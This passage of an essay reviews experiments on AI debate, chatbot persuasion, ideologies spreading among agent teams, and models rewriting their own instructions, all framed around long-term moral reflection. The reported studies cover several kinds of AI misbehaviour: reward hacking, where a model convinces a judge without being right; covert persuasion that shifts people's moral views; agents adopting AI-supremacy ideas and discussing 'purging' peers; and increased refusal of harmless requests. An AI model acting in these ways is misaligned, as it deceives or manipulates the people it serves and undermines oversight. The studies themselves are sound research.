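But the polls may escape capture only because so little depends on them. Shapiro notes that they have no authority to decide anything, and asks why anyone should pay attention to a purely consultative body. Leighninger (2026), who is more sympathetic, writes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that technically excellent deliberations often produce thoughtful recommendations that no one acts on. Shapiro's example of a body that deliberated well is the British House of Lords after it lost most of its real powers in 1911. He finds that it has become more assertive and more partisan since reforms in 1999 gave it more legitimacy.

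If a poll's results were legally binding, lobbyists would have good reason to contact the 526 participants before they reached Dallas, or to get an ally onto the committee that checks the briefings. Organizers can keep names secret for a weekend, but they could hardly do so for a reflection that lasts generations. People would also have reason to put far more effort into capturing a reflection that sets the goals of a powerful AI than into gaining a seat in the House of Lords.

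## Debates and persuasion experiments: whether convincing arguments are true

Experiments with deliberating citizens mostly record how opinions changed, because policy questions such as immigration have no agreed answers to check those opinions against. Researchers in AI safety have tested more directly whether convincing arguments are true, by having AI systems argue about questions with known answers and counting how often a judge ends up believing the truth. If true claims reliably beat false ones, competition between ideas during reflection would do little harm, because it would favour ideas with merit.

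### Why lying might be harder than catching a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge, who knows less than either system, then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

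Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them all, so the debater must also state how many there are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong. The opponent points to that half, the debater splits it again, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add and check whether that one number is prime, so a debater who expects this process gains nothing by lying at the start.

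Irving and colleagues ran a small debate experiment with images of handwritten digits. One program argued for the correct digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a third program, the judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest program had to name a particular wrong digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the dishonest program could change its answer. Positions on what makes a life worthwhile are often vague enough for a debater to change them in the same way.

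### What an opponent changes

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but a tool checked whether the debaters' quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

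| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposed debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive, for instance by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Anna searched for arguments in much the same way. In the experiments, selecting for persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate when an opponent could reply, but less accurate when a lone adviser argued unopposed.

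Chatbots that discuss politics with one person at a time resemble the lone adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that methods that made these chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The debaters in the story experiment had read something that the judge had not, and a genuine quotation could settle the matter. A debate about values may not offer these advantages. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that earlier experiments in which the judge could see everything found weak benefits from debate or none.

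Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps in that harder setting. One model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a second said whether the answer was right, and a weaker model judged. In three of five combinations of models, the second model's criticism improved the judge's score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 points out of 100. In the other two it made no clear difference. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them, though five combinations are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect, so a competent objection may matter more than a long exchange.

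### Human judges and panels

People also do better with two debaters than with one adviser, though they still make many mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of a strong model raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone adviser, that share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

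An improvement of this size could matter a great deal in a large group. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, each with the same chance of being right. Raising that chance from 41.3% to 57.6% would raise the majority's chance of being right from about 4% to about 94%. But as with Anna's checkers, adding more judges helps little if the same argument misleads them all.

In the real groups, which were much smaller, voting weighted by confidence was correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not further improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

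Debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Copies with true beliefs were right 91.4% of the time before reading a debate and 93.4% after. The accuracy of copies with false beliefs fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, although they had read the same arguments. By contrast, debates raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs from 3.5% to 20.2%.

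When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their answers, a member in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time and a member in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority members who were right changed their answers somewhat more often than those who were wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for confidence. Discussion did improve accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven drawn from different models. As in the deliberative polls, mixed groups seem to gain more from discussion than uniform ones.

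### Training debaters to win

Over a long reflection, participants would have time to learn which kinds of argument succeed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of learning in an AI model that solved mathematics problems and was rewarded whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions while fewer were right, so the model had learned to convince the judge without getting better at mathematics.

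Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers produced 77.3%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the higher peak because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

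In preliminary runs, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers solved this by capping critiques at 150 words, but acknowledged that the cap also kept the critic from making subtle points. They could measure the judge's accuracy because they knew the answers. In a debate about values, observers might conclude from the critic's wins that every proposal it attacked was bad.

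### Flaws that neither side can find

The example with prime numbers works because the opponent can tell which half contains the error. In Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, human debaters argued about physics problems, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could only say there was probably a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long, sound argument.

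Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge checks 50 at random. The judge has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the argument looks the same to the judge as one with no mistakes, so the judge must trust both kinds of argument or neither, unless something else distinguishes them.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose different rules. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. To win, the prover must identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator can assign low probabilities and the argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average beat a dishonest prover without much more computing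 power than the prover has.

Some true conclusions also lose under these rules. The prover needs an argument whose conclusion would still hold if the probabilities of its steps changed slightly, and for some truths the prover may be unable to find one. A chain of twenty independent steps, each 95% likely, has only a 36% chance of containing no error. People who reflected under these rules would be hard to mislead through a long series of plausible steps, but they would also miss any moral insight they could reach only through such a series.

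### Rhetoric and speaking order

Presentation affects the verdict even when the judge can follow every step. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. The 68 debates included versions in which either the truthful side or its opponent used rhetoric aimed at a common weakness in human judgement, such as the tendency to be impressed by jargon.

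On average, the rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The experiment was too small to show whether any single technique worked. Liu and colleagues also kept only debates in which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Still, the advantage remained even though the truthful side could reply.

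Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of this gap may reflect which stories were easier. Among participants who explained their decisions, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A dispute about whether people should keep their capacity for grief has no obvious equivalent of physical evidence.

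### Changing moral judgements

Conversation with a chatbot can shift moral judgements too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that talked about non-moral matters. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

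The participants rated the cases again immediately afterwards, and 47 did so again 14 to 16 days later. The table shows their average ratings. Only 26 of the 47 had an initial rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
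| No moral persuasion | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Cohen's d measures effect size in standard deviations, and researchers commonly call 0.8 large. For stricter judgements, d was about 1.6 straight after the conversation and above 2 at the follow-up two weeks later. For more lenient ones, it was about 0.8 and then 1.1. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing over that time, but the ratings at the two points did not differ significantly, so the data support persistence better than growth.

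Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean as an explanation for the changes in ratings. This was a concern because unusually high ratings tend to fall when people repeat them and unusually low ones tend to rise, and the chatbot was pushing in the same directions. The control cases mixed high and low ratings, so these movements could have cancelled out in their average. The study is small, and the chatbot had much less consistent effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer, so it may have changed how they used the rating scale more than what they would do.

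Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which suggests that they did not notice its influence. The chatbot could also persuade people to judge either more strictly or more leniently. Carlsmith discusses testing a method by whether it would have worked for any conclusion, and this result counts against treating the new judgements as insights under that test. But the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and some of the original ratings may have been too extreme.

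### AI models debating moral dilemmas

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had AI models argue with each other about 1,000 everyday conflicts. The cases came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault, and the researchers chose the ones that had divided the forum's users most. The models could blame the person posting, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. They had up to four rounds to agree.

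When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41% of cases. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed but later agreed on 290 dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its debates with Gemini, so at least 284 of these agreements were on its original verdict.

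GPT-4.1 also excused the storyteller much more often, in 79% to 85% of its first verdicts, compared with about half of Gemini's. It would have won most of these debates by refusing to change its verdict, whatever the quality of its reasons. The final agreements alone therefore don't show that discussion revealed the storytellers to be mostly innocent, though they may have been, and GPT-4.1 may have been right to keep its verdicts.

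The stubbornness disappeared when the models took turns, and GPT-4.1 became the most conformist of the three. Its odds of giving a verdict rose about ninefold for each model that had already given that verdict in the round. Debates between Claude and GPT-4.1 ended in the first round almost 90% of the time if Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. In debates among all three, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of cases towards excusing the storyteller when it spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

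The models' reasons converged along with their verdicts. For example, Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal autonomy. Someone who read only the closing statements might therefore see a shared moral outlook that resulted partly from the timing of the models' turns. Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that newer models have replaced these three and may behave differently. The experiment also had no independent judge, and the instructions asked the models to find the correct verdict rather than to defeat an opponent. When the researchers told them to put convincing the opponent first, the models changed their verdicts less often and agreed less often.

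### From facts to values

Many moral arguments contain factual claims, and the debate experiments apply fairly directly to those claims. A dispute about fish farming, for example, depends partly on whether fish feel pain, a question much like the scientific ones on which debate helped human judges. An opponent can also point out contradictions between someone's principles. Debate should therefore help remove moral conclusions that rest on a factual mistake or an inconsistency, provided the judge can recognize the correction.

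The remaining disagreement is harder to resolve. The argument about prime numbers ends with one number that the judge can check, but an argument about grief might end with the claim that a life without it would be shallow, which the judge can only test against their own reaction. If that reaction comes from an unexamined upbringing, splitting the argument into smaller pieces will not correct it. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could expect debate to work for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion.

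Even when no one knows the right answer to a moral question, researchers can rerun a debate about it under different conditions, much as an AI could repeat an extrapolation. They can reverse the speaking order, give the more skilful debater the other side, or rewrite the arguments in plain language. If the verdict changes, someone could average the results, but they would have to justify both the averaging and their choice of what to vary. Reruns would also fail to reveal any bias that every judge shares. Irving and colleagues suggested choosing questions on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias, and testing whether longer debates reduce it. That requires agreement about what counts as a bias. It is easier to agree that favouring a side because of when it spoke is a bias than to agree that favouring one's own country is.

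Failures on factual questions probably carry over to values more readily than successes do. If rhetoric can help an innocent suspect look guilty when the evidence is on the page, it has at least as much scope to persuade when there is no such evidence. The effect may differ in size, though, because people aren't very attached to their first guess about a detective story and may defend a moral conviction much harder. The judgements that shifted in the Hong Kong experiment concerned ordinary misconduct, not the participants' deepest commitments, and nobody argued the other side. Repeating the experiment with a second, opposing chatbot would show whether their effects cancel out or the more skilful one wins.

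## AI models that talk only to each other or revise themselves

Unlike the debate experiments, a long reflection would have no outside judge or answer key. Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to that situation. Researchers left AI models to talk only to one another, or let a model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions, and recorded how the views they expressed changed. The models were not competing for customers or votes. However, the runs were short, and developers had already trained the models to favor certain opinions and ways of speaking, so other minds might behave differently under the same conditions.

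### Contagious ideas in a team of agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread because the AI agents that adopt them pass them on. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as writing files and sending messages. In the main experiment, six agents running the same model formed a team. Five worked on a programming project. The sixth had an ideology in its instructions and could only send messages to the others. Each agent had 30 turns.

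The researchers tried four ideologies. They class two of them, concern for the welfare of AI systems and love of whales, as benign. The other two were the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans. At the end, each programming agent learned that it was about to lose all memory of the session except a file of its own notes, and it had one last chance to add to them. A separate model scored the notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy, counted as adoption. An agent that had only agreed with a colleague out of politeness would probably score lower.

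The benign ideologies spread more widely. Gemini 3 Flash adopted all four, while Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted only the benign ones. Of six models compared, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. All but DeepSeek adopted concern for AI welfare, and DeepSeek's failure to do so seems to have come from not using its notes properly.

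In one team of Haiku agents, the programmers began writing software to translate the clicks of sperm whales. They planned to contact whale researchers but couldn't because they had no email. In Gemini teams that adopted the harmful ideologies, agents often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who had not joined. Some of these discussions involved only agents that had started as ordinary programmers. Pressure to conform can therefore develop in a group that faces no outside threat.

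Much of the ideology's spread depended on the agent that started with it and kept promoting it. When that agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest, few adopted the ideology.

### What kind of change this was

The researchers had selected the messages for how well they spread, so the experiment shows that people can find contagious ideas if they look for them, but not how often an honest discussion would produce one. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread ideas this way but no great success.

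The agents also selected among ideas themselves. Attempts to find a version of AI supremacy that Haiku would adopt always failed, although the same method worked for whales. The content of the ideas helped cause this difference in success, so it counts as selection by Godfrey-Smith's test. The selection favored the less harmful ideas, probably because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. That training would do little to stop a mistaken doctrine that sounded kind.

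A second experiment passed ideas along a chain of up to ten links. An agent carrying an idea met a new agent, which then lost all its memory except its files before meeting the next one. Many ideas kept spreading while their content changed. A message about American dominance became a reminder that the agents depended on a common type of processor and operating system. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and became a promise to treat the next mind as real.

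Papadopoulos and colleagues call this mutational drift, though the changes had a direction. Agents retold the message in their own words, often making it more palatable to themselves, and it blended with their default instructions to be helpful. This is closer to the convergent transformation that Acerbi and colleagues describe. After a thousand years of retelling, a doctrine might still have many followers but share little with the version that first persuaded people.

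The successful messages shared a strange style, whatever their ideology, with references to resonance, consciousness, persistent memory and networks of nodes. These themes do not seem to explain why the messages spread, because the researchers found similar themes in new messages that had not gone through selection. Consciousness and persistence appeared in 99% of the successful messages and 96% of the new ones. Resonance was slightly less common in the successful messages, at 22% compared with 29%, and the idea of a coming great unity was much less common, at 14% compared with 50%.

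Most of the shared style therefore came from the model that wrote the messages. The themes may still have helped messages spread somewhat, since messages without them spread less well on average, particularly harmful messages. Someone studying a finished reflection could make the same mistake. If all the surviving doctrines included praise for humility, this might be because such praise helped them survive, or because nearly every doctrine had included it from the start. Telling the difference would require a record of the doctrines that died out.

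### Warnings as a defence

The simplest and most effective defence was a paragraph added to an agent's standing instructions that warned of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". It made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to select messages that could get past it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from the carrier's instructions. The warning then spread from agent to agent, much as the ideas had.

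The test was narrower than the experiment with teams. It used chains of paired agents and messages that asked for a particular action, such as creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency. An instruction to do something odd and pass it on is fairly easy to recognize once someone has described the pattern, but a doctrine that spreads because it is pleasant to think about may be harder to spot.

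A general suspicion of ideas that include a call to spread them would also have counted against the abolition of slavery, since abolitionists wanted their converts to persuade others. A warning about such ideas is most useful if it leads people to examine them more carefully, not reject them automatically. A faction could also write the warning so that it describes its rivals' views as mind viruses.

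Agents with no defined identity or task were the easiest to infect. Having a task helped mainly because carriers focused on it and didn't pass the idea on. Agents were more cautious when the conversation appeared to be on a social network. Greater ability did not reliably protect them. In these chains, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

How far an idea spread also depended on where its carriers kept it. Carriers that had written it into their standing instructions, which they read at the start of every session, passed it to the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for those that had saved it in another file. If each carrier met three new agents, the first rate would give 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 new carriers per carrier, so one carrier would lead to about 150 in the tenth generation. At the second rate, each carrier would produce about 0.5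 new ones and the idea would die out.

Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions should therefore slow the spread of such ideas. But reflecting on what to value requires the freedom to revise basic commitments, so applying this defence fully would defeat much of the purpose of reflection.

### Two copies of one model in conversation

Views can also change when nobody is trying to spread them. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages, with instructions to explore any topic they liked. Six models each held five such conversations and then answered questionnaires with the conversation still in context. One questionnaire has 18 statements about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and another has 42 questions about subjects such as human nature, truth and morality.

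Before the conversations, the models rated the world lower on all four qualities than a sample of 5,171 people had. Afterwards, their ratings rose on all four and moved closer to the human range. They also became more likely to say that truth and morality are relative, that nature is conscious and that events are determined, and less likely to favor mechanistic explanations. The instruction to explore freely changed some answers by itself, but the conversations changed them more.

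Some conversations ended in a state that Anthropic reported in 2025 and named the "spiritual bliss" attractor. The copies thank each other profusely, their language becomes spiritual and abstract, and eventually they may exchange little more than single words. One conversation between copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ended with both repeating "Presence". Lopez-Sola and colleagues analysed conversations from seven models. Four of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, usually reached this state within the first half of a conversation.

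Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Two copies of Grok followed a lawsuit about a flood through one appeal after another, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano wrote a myth and ended up discussing how to lay it out as a PDF.

### What moved them without a rival

No participant stood to gain from winning, and no faction was looking for converts. For each of the four models that reached bliss, separate conversations between copies of the model tended to end similarly. Chance alone explains this poorly, because it would have made the endings differ, so these models seem to have had an attractor. Grok and GPT-4.1 nano look more like cases of drift, since each of their conversations developed differently.

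One possible mechanism is that each copy answers the other's tone with a little more of the same. Suppose messages have a warmth between 0 and 10, and each reply closes a tenth of the gap between the previous message's warmth and 10. After n replies, a conversation that started at warmth w has reached

10 − (10 − w) × 0.9ⁿ

Two conversations that start at 2 and 5 reach nearly the same value after 30 replies (9.7 and 9.8), though neither contains an argument.

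The experiment does not show that this happened. Pairing each model with a different one would test whether a partner with different tendencies breaks the pattern.

A conversation can also change which questions a model will answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally answered all 42 worldview questions, but it declined all of them when its conversation was in its context. Its stated reason was that the conversation had established its lack of privileged access to the truth about its own nature. This could be a sensible conclusion or just a temporary effect of the conversation, and Haiku's explanation is weak evidence either way.

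The conversations also made several models safer. The researchers sent them 300 harmful requests about subjects such as chemistry and medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 already responded safely nearly every time. The share of safe responses rose in the other five models, by a lot for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, less for Grok and hardly at all for GPT-4.1 nano. Gemini and DeepSeek did not become more likely to refuse harmless requests, but Grok refused about six times as many as before.

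Safety improved more after conversations that reached bliss. But most of those conversations came from different models than the ones that didn't reach it, so bliss itself may not have caused the difference. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. Even if a model did become safer, that wouldn't show that its new beliefs were true, just as people may become gentler after deciding that nature is conscious, whether or not it is.

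### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their answers. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov told the models to make themselves happier, to make themselves better by their own definition, or to do whatever they liked. Each of six models made three attempts under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. Most runs could continue for up to 20 versions.

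| Model | Runs it declared finished | Drafts it rejected | New version better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

The last column comes from a check on runs in which the model was trying to improve. The same model, following its earlier prompt, compared answers written under the earlier and later prompts without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if it held when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

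Whether a run finished depended more on the model than on its task, but models finished 83% of runs when they could do as they liked and only 39% when they had to improve themselves. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions without it stopping. About 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version had not been in the previous one, but in 20 comparisons the model could not reliably tell the resulting answers apart. GPT-4o rejected very few drafts, so there was hardly any selection and the changes in its wording were probably close to drift.

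GPT-5.1's revisions are an example of selection by a poor measure. It adopted longer and more elaborate prompts, although under its earlier prompt it preferred the earlier version's answers by 8 comparisons to 3. Gemini, when asked to make itself happier, cycled through identities. In one run it called itself the Weaver, then rejected that identity because a tapestry is dead and became the Gardener, who grows things. It then described the Gardener's responsibilities as a burden and became the Resonator, then the Prism, and later the Weaver again, giving a reason for each change.

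Even the runs that finished may have stopped while improvements were still possible. No model considered that a single test conversation might be misleading, or repeated a test to find out. Stroganov's models stopped when they judged that they had done enough, and some models are much more inclined to judge this than others. If an AI followed Yudkowsky's proposal to repeat an extrapolation until the answer stops changing, its habits could likewise determine when that happens.

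### Values that persisted on paper

For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs. They were there from the first version, and GPT-4o kept them through all 101 versions of its longest run. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value. At first sight, this is good evidence that values can survive much unsupervised revision.

The runs also provide some evidence of an attractor. Final prompts by the same model shared more value words than final prompts by different models, with an average overlap of 0.59 compared with 0.48, where 1 means identical sets. Stroganov could ask five of the models about their values without any self-revision, and each one's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. But every run began with an empty prompt, so the runs mainly show that the models kept values they had acquired in training.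 To show that honesty attracts a model from many starting points, someone would have to begin with a prompt that praised deception and see whether the model returned to honesty.

Some values also disappeared. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped at least one of the four sets of words that Stroganov tracked, which covered honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once reduced its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It removed any mention of helpfulness or uncertainty on the grounds that instructions for applying its values were unnecessary.

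All these results concern what the prompts contain. Stroganov did not test whether a model lied less, or took fewer dangerous actions, after writing that it valued honesty. This matters because large changes in the text during GPT-4o's longest run made no difference that the model could detect in its answers. A model could also gradually become more willing to mislead while the word "honesty" stayed in its prompt. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

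A model can also settle on bad values. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a small, older model to correct its own text. Its output settled after about six rounds on average. Its internal activity moved away from patterns associated with toxic language and stayed away when the instructions were moral, but settled on the toxic side when they were immoral. A single immoral instruction after several moral ones immediately moved it towards toxicity. The stable result therefore depended on the instructions the researchers kept giving it.

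### Simulated people who do not hold their assigned values

The models in these experiments spoke as themselves, but coherent extrapolated volition would need an AI to represent other people, most of whom disagree with it and with one another. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested how well current models do this. They had a model play each of about 1,200 people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The model received the person's age, country, religion, work and other details, and their position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression.

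Each simulated person had about six conversations with others on subjects such as water limits for farmers or the retirement age. After each conversation, the model saved a summary to guide that person's later ones. Another model judged which values each person had expressed. The table's first two columns of results use the stricter of two scoring rules. At the start, 19.8% of the people held moderate positions on both scales.

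| Model | Expressed their assigned values at first | Changed later | Moderate on both scales at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% |

More than half the simulated people failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Under the more lenient rule, 52.5% of GPT-4o's simulated people succeeded, while the other models still stayed below half. Once a simulated person expressed a set of values, those values rarely changed. A researcher who measured only later changes would therefore conclude that the simulation was very stable, even though many of its people had the wrong values from the start.

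With all three models, the errors raised the share of people with traditional and survival values, from 10.3% of the original group to between 18% and 39% of the final one. This shared direction makes random drift a poor explanation. Ideas also had little time to compete before the first errors appeared, so the models' own tendencies probably pulled their characters towards certain positions. The later changes are too small to classify with confidence, because the judge's ratings agreed only moderately with those of two human readers.

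More detail about a person did not necessarily help. When Atif and colleagues gave the models only a person's values and left out facts such as age and country, GPT-4o expressed the assigned values 71% of the time and Gemini 68%. Part of the improvement may come from the different sample, since this smaller test used 82 people chosen to cover every combination of values evenly. But it is also plausible that details such as religion and job lead a model to express stereotypical views of such people instead. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found a similar effect from a single sentence, which told models that they were tax accountants and made them more favorable to hierarchical authority and to a human-centred view of nature.

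The strongest predictor of failure was an instruction to speak persuasively, which multiplied the odds of not expressing the assigned values by 3 to 5. The researchers assigned speaking styles at random, so the instruction itself probably caused much of this increase. They suspect that it leads a model to use general habits of argument instead of the person's outlook. In a debate, the simulated people who won the most converts might then represent their originals worst, and their success would spread the model's views under other people's names.

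### Checking an extrapolation that uses simulated people

These failures suggest that anyone who wants to predict humanity's reflection with simulated people would first have to show that each one starts with the views of the person it represents. Only then would it make sense to study how they change each other's minds. Even small errors in the starting views could change the result. In the earlier example of people who adopt the majority view of three others, a ten-point difference in initial support was enough to reverse the outcome. Two of the three models here inflated one group's share by more than 25 points.

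Comparing different AI models might not reveal such an error, since all three models made the same kind of mistake. A better check is to have real people and their simulated versions discuss the same questions separately, and see whether people who know them can tell which is which. Survey answers alone would be too easy a test, because a model can repeat a stated opinion on a questionnaire and still fail to argue from it in conversation.

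A defender of coherent extrapolated volition can reply that Yudkowsky had in mind a superintelligence with a detailed model of each mind, whereas these models worked from a paragraph of facts. Such an AI might well represent people's present views accurately, and this could be checked by comparing the simulated people with the real ones. But after the simulated people have reflected for a thousand years, there are no real counterparts to compare them with, so a shift toward ideas the AI is biased toward would look the same as moral progress.
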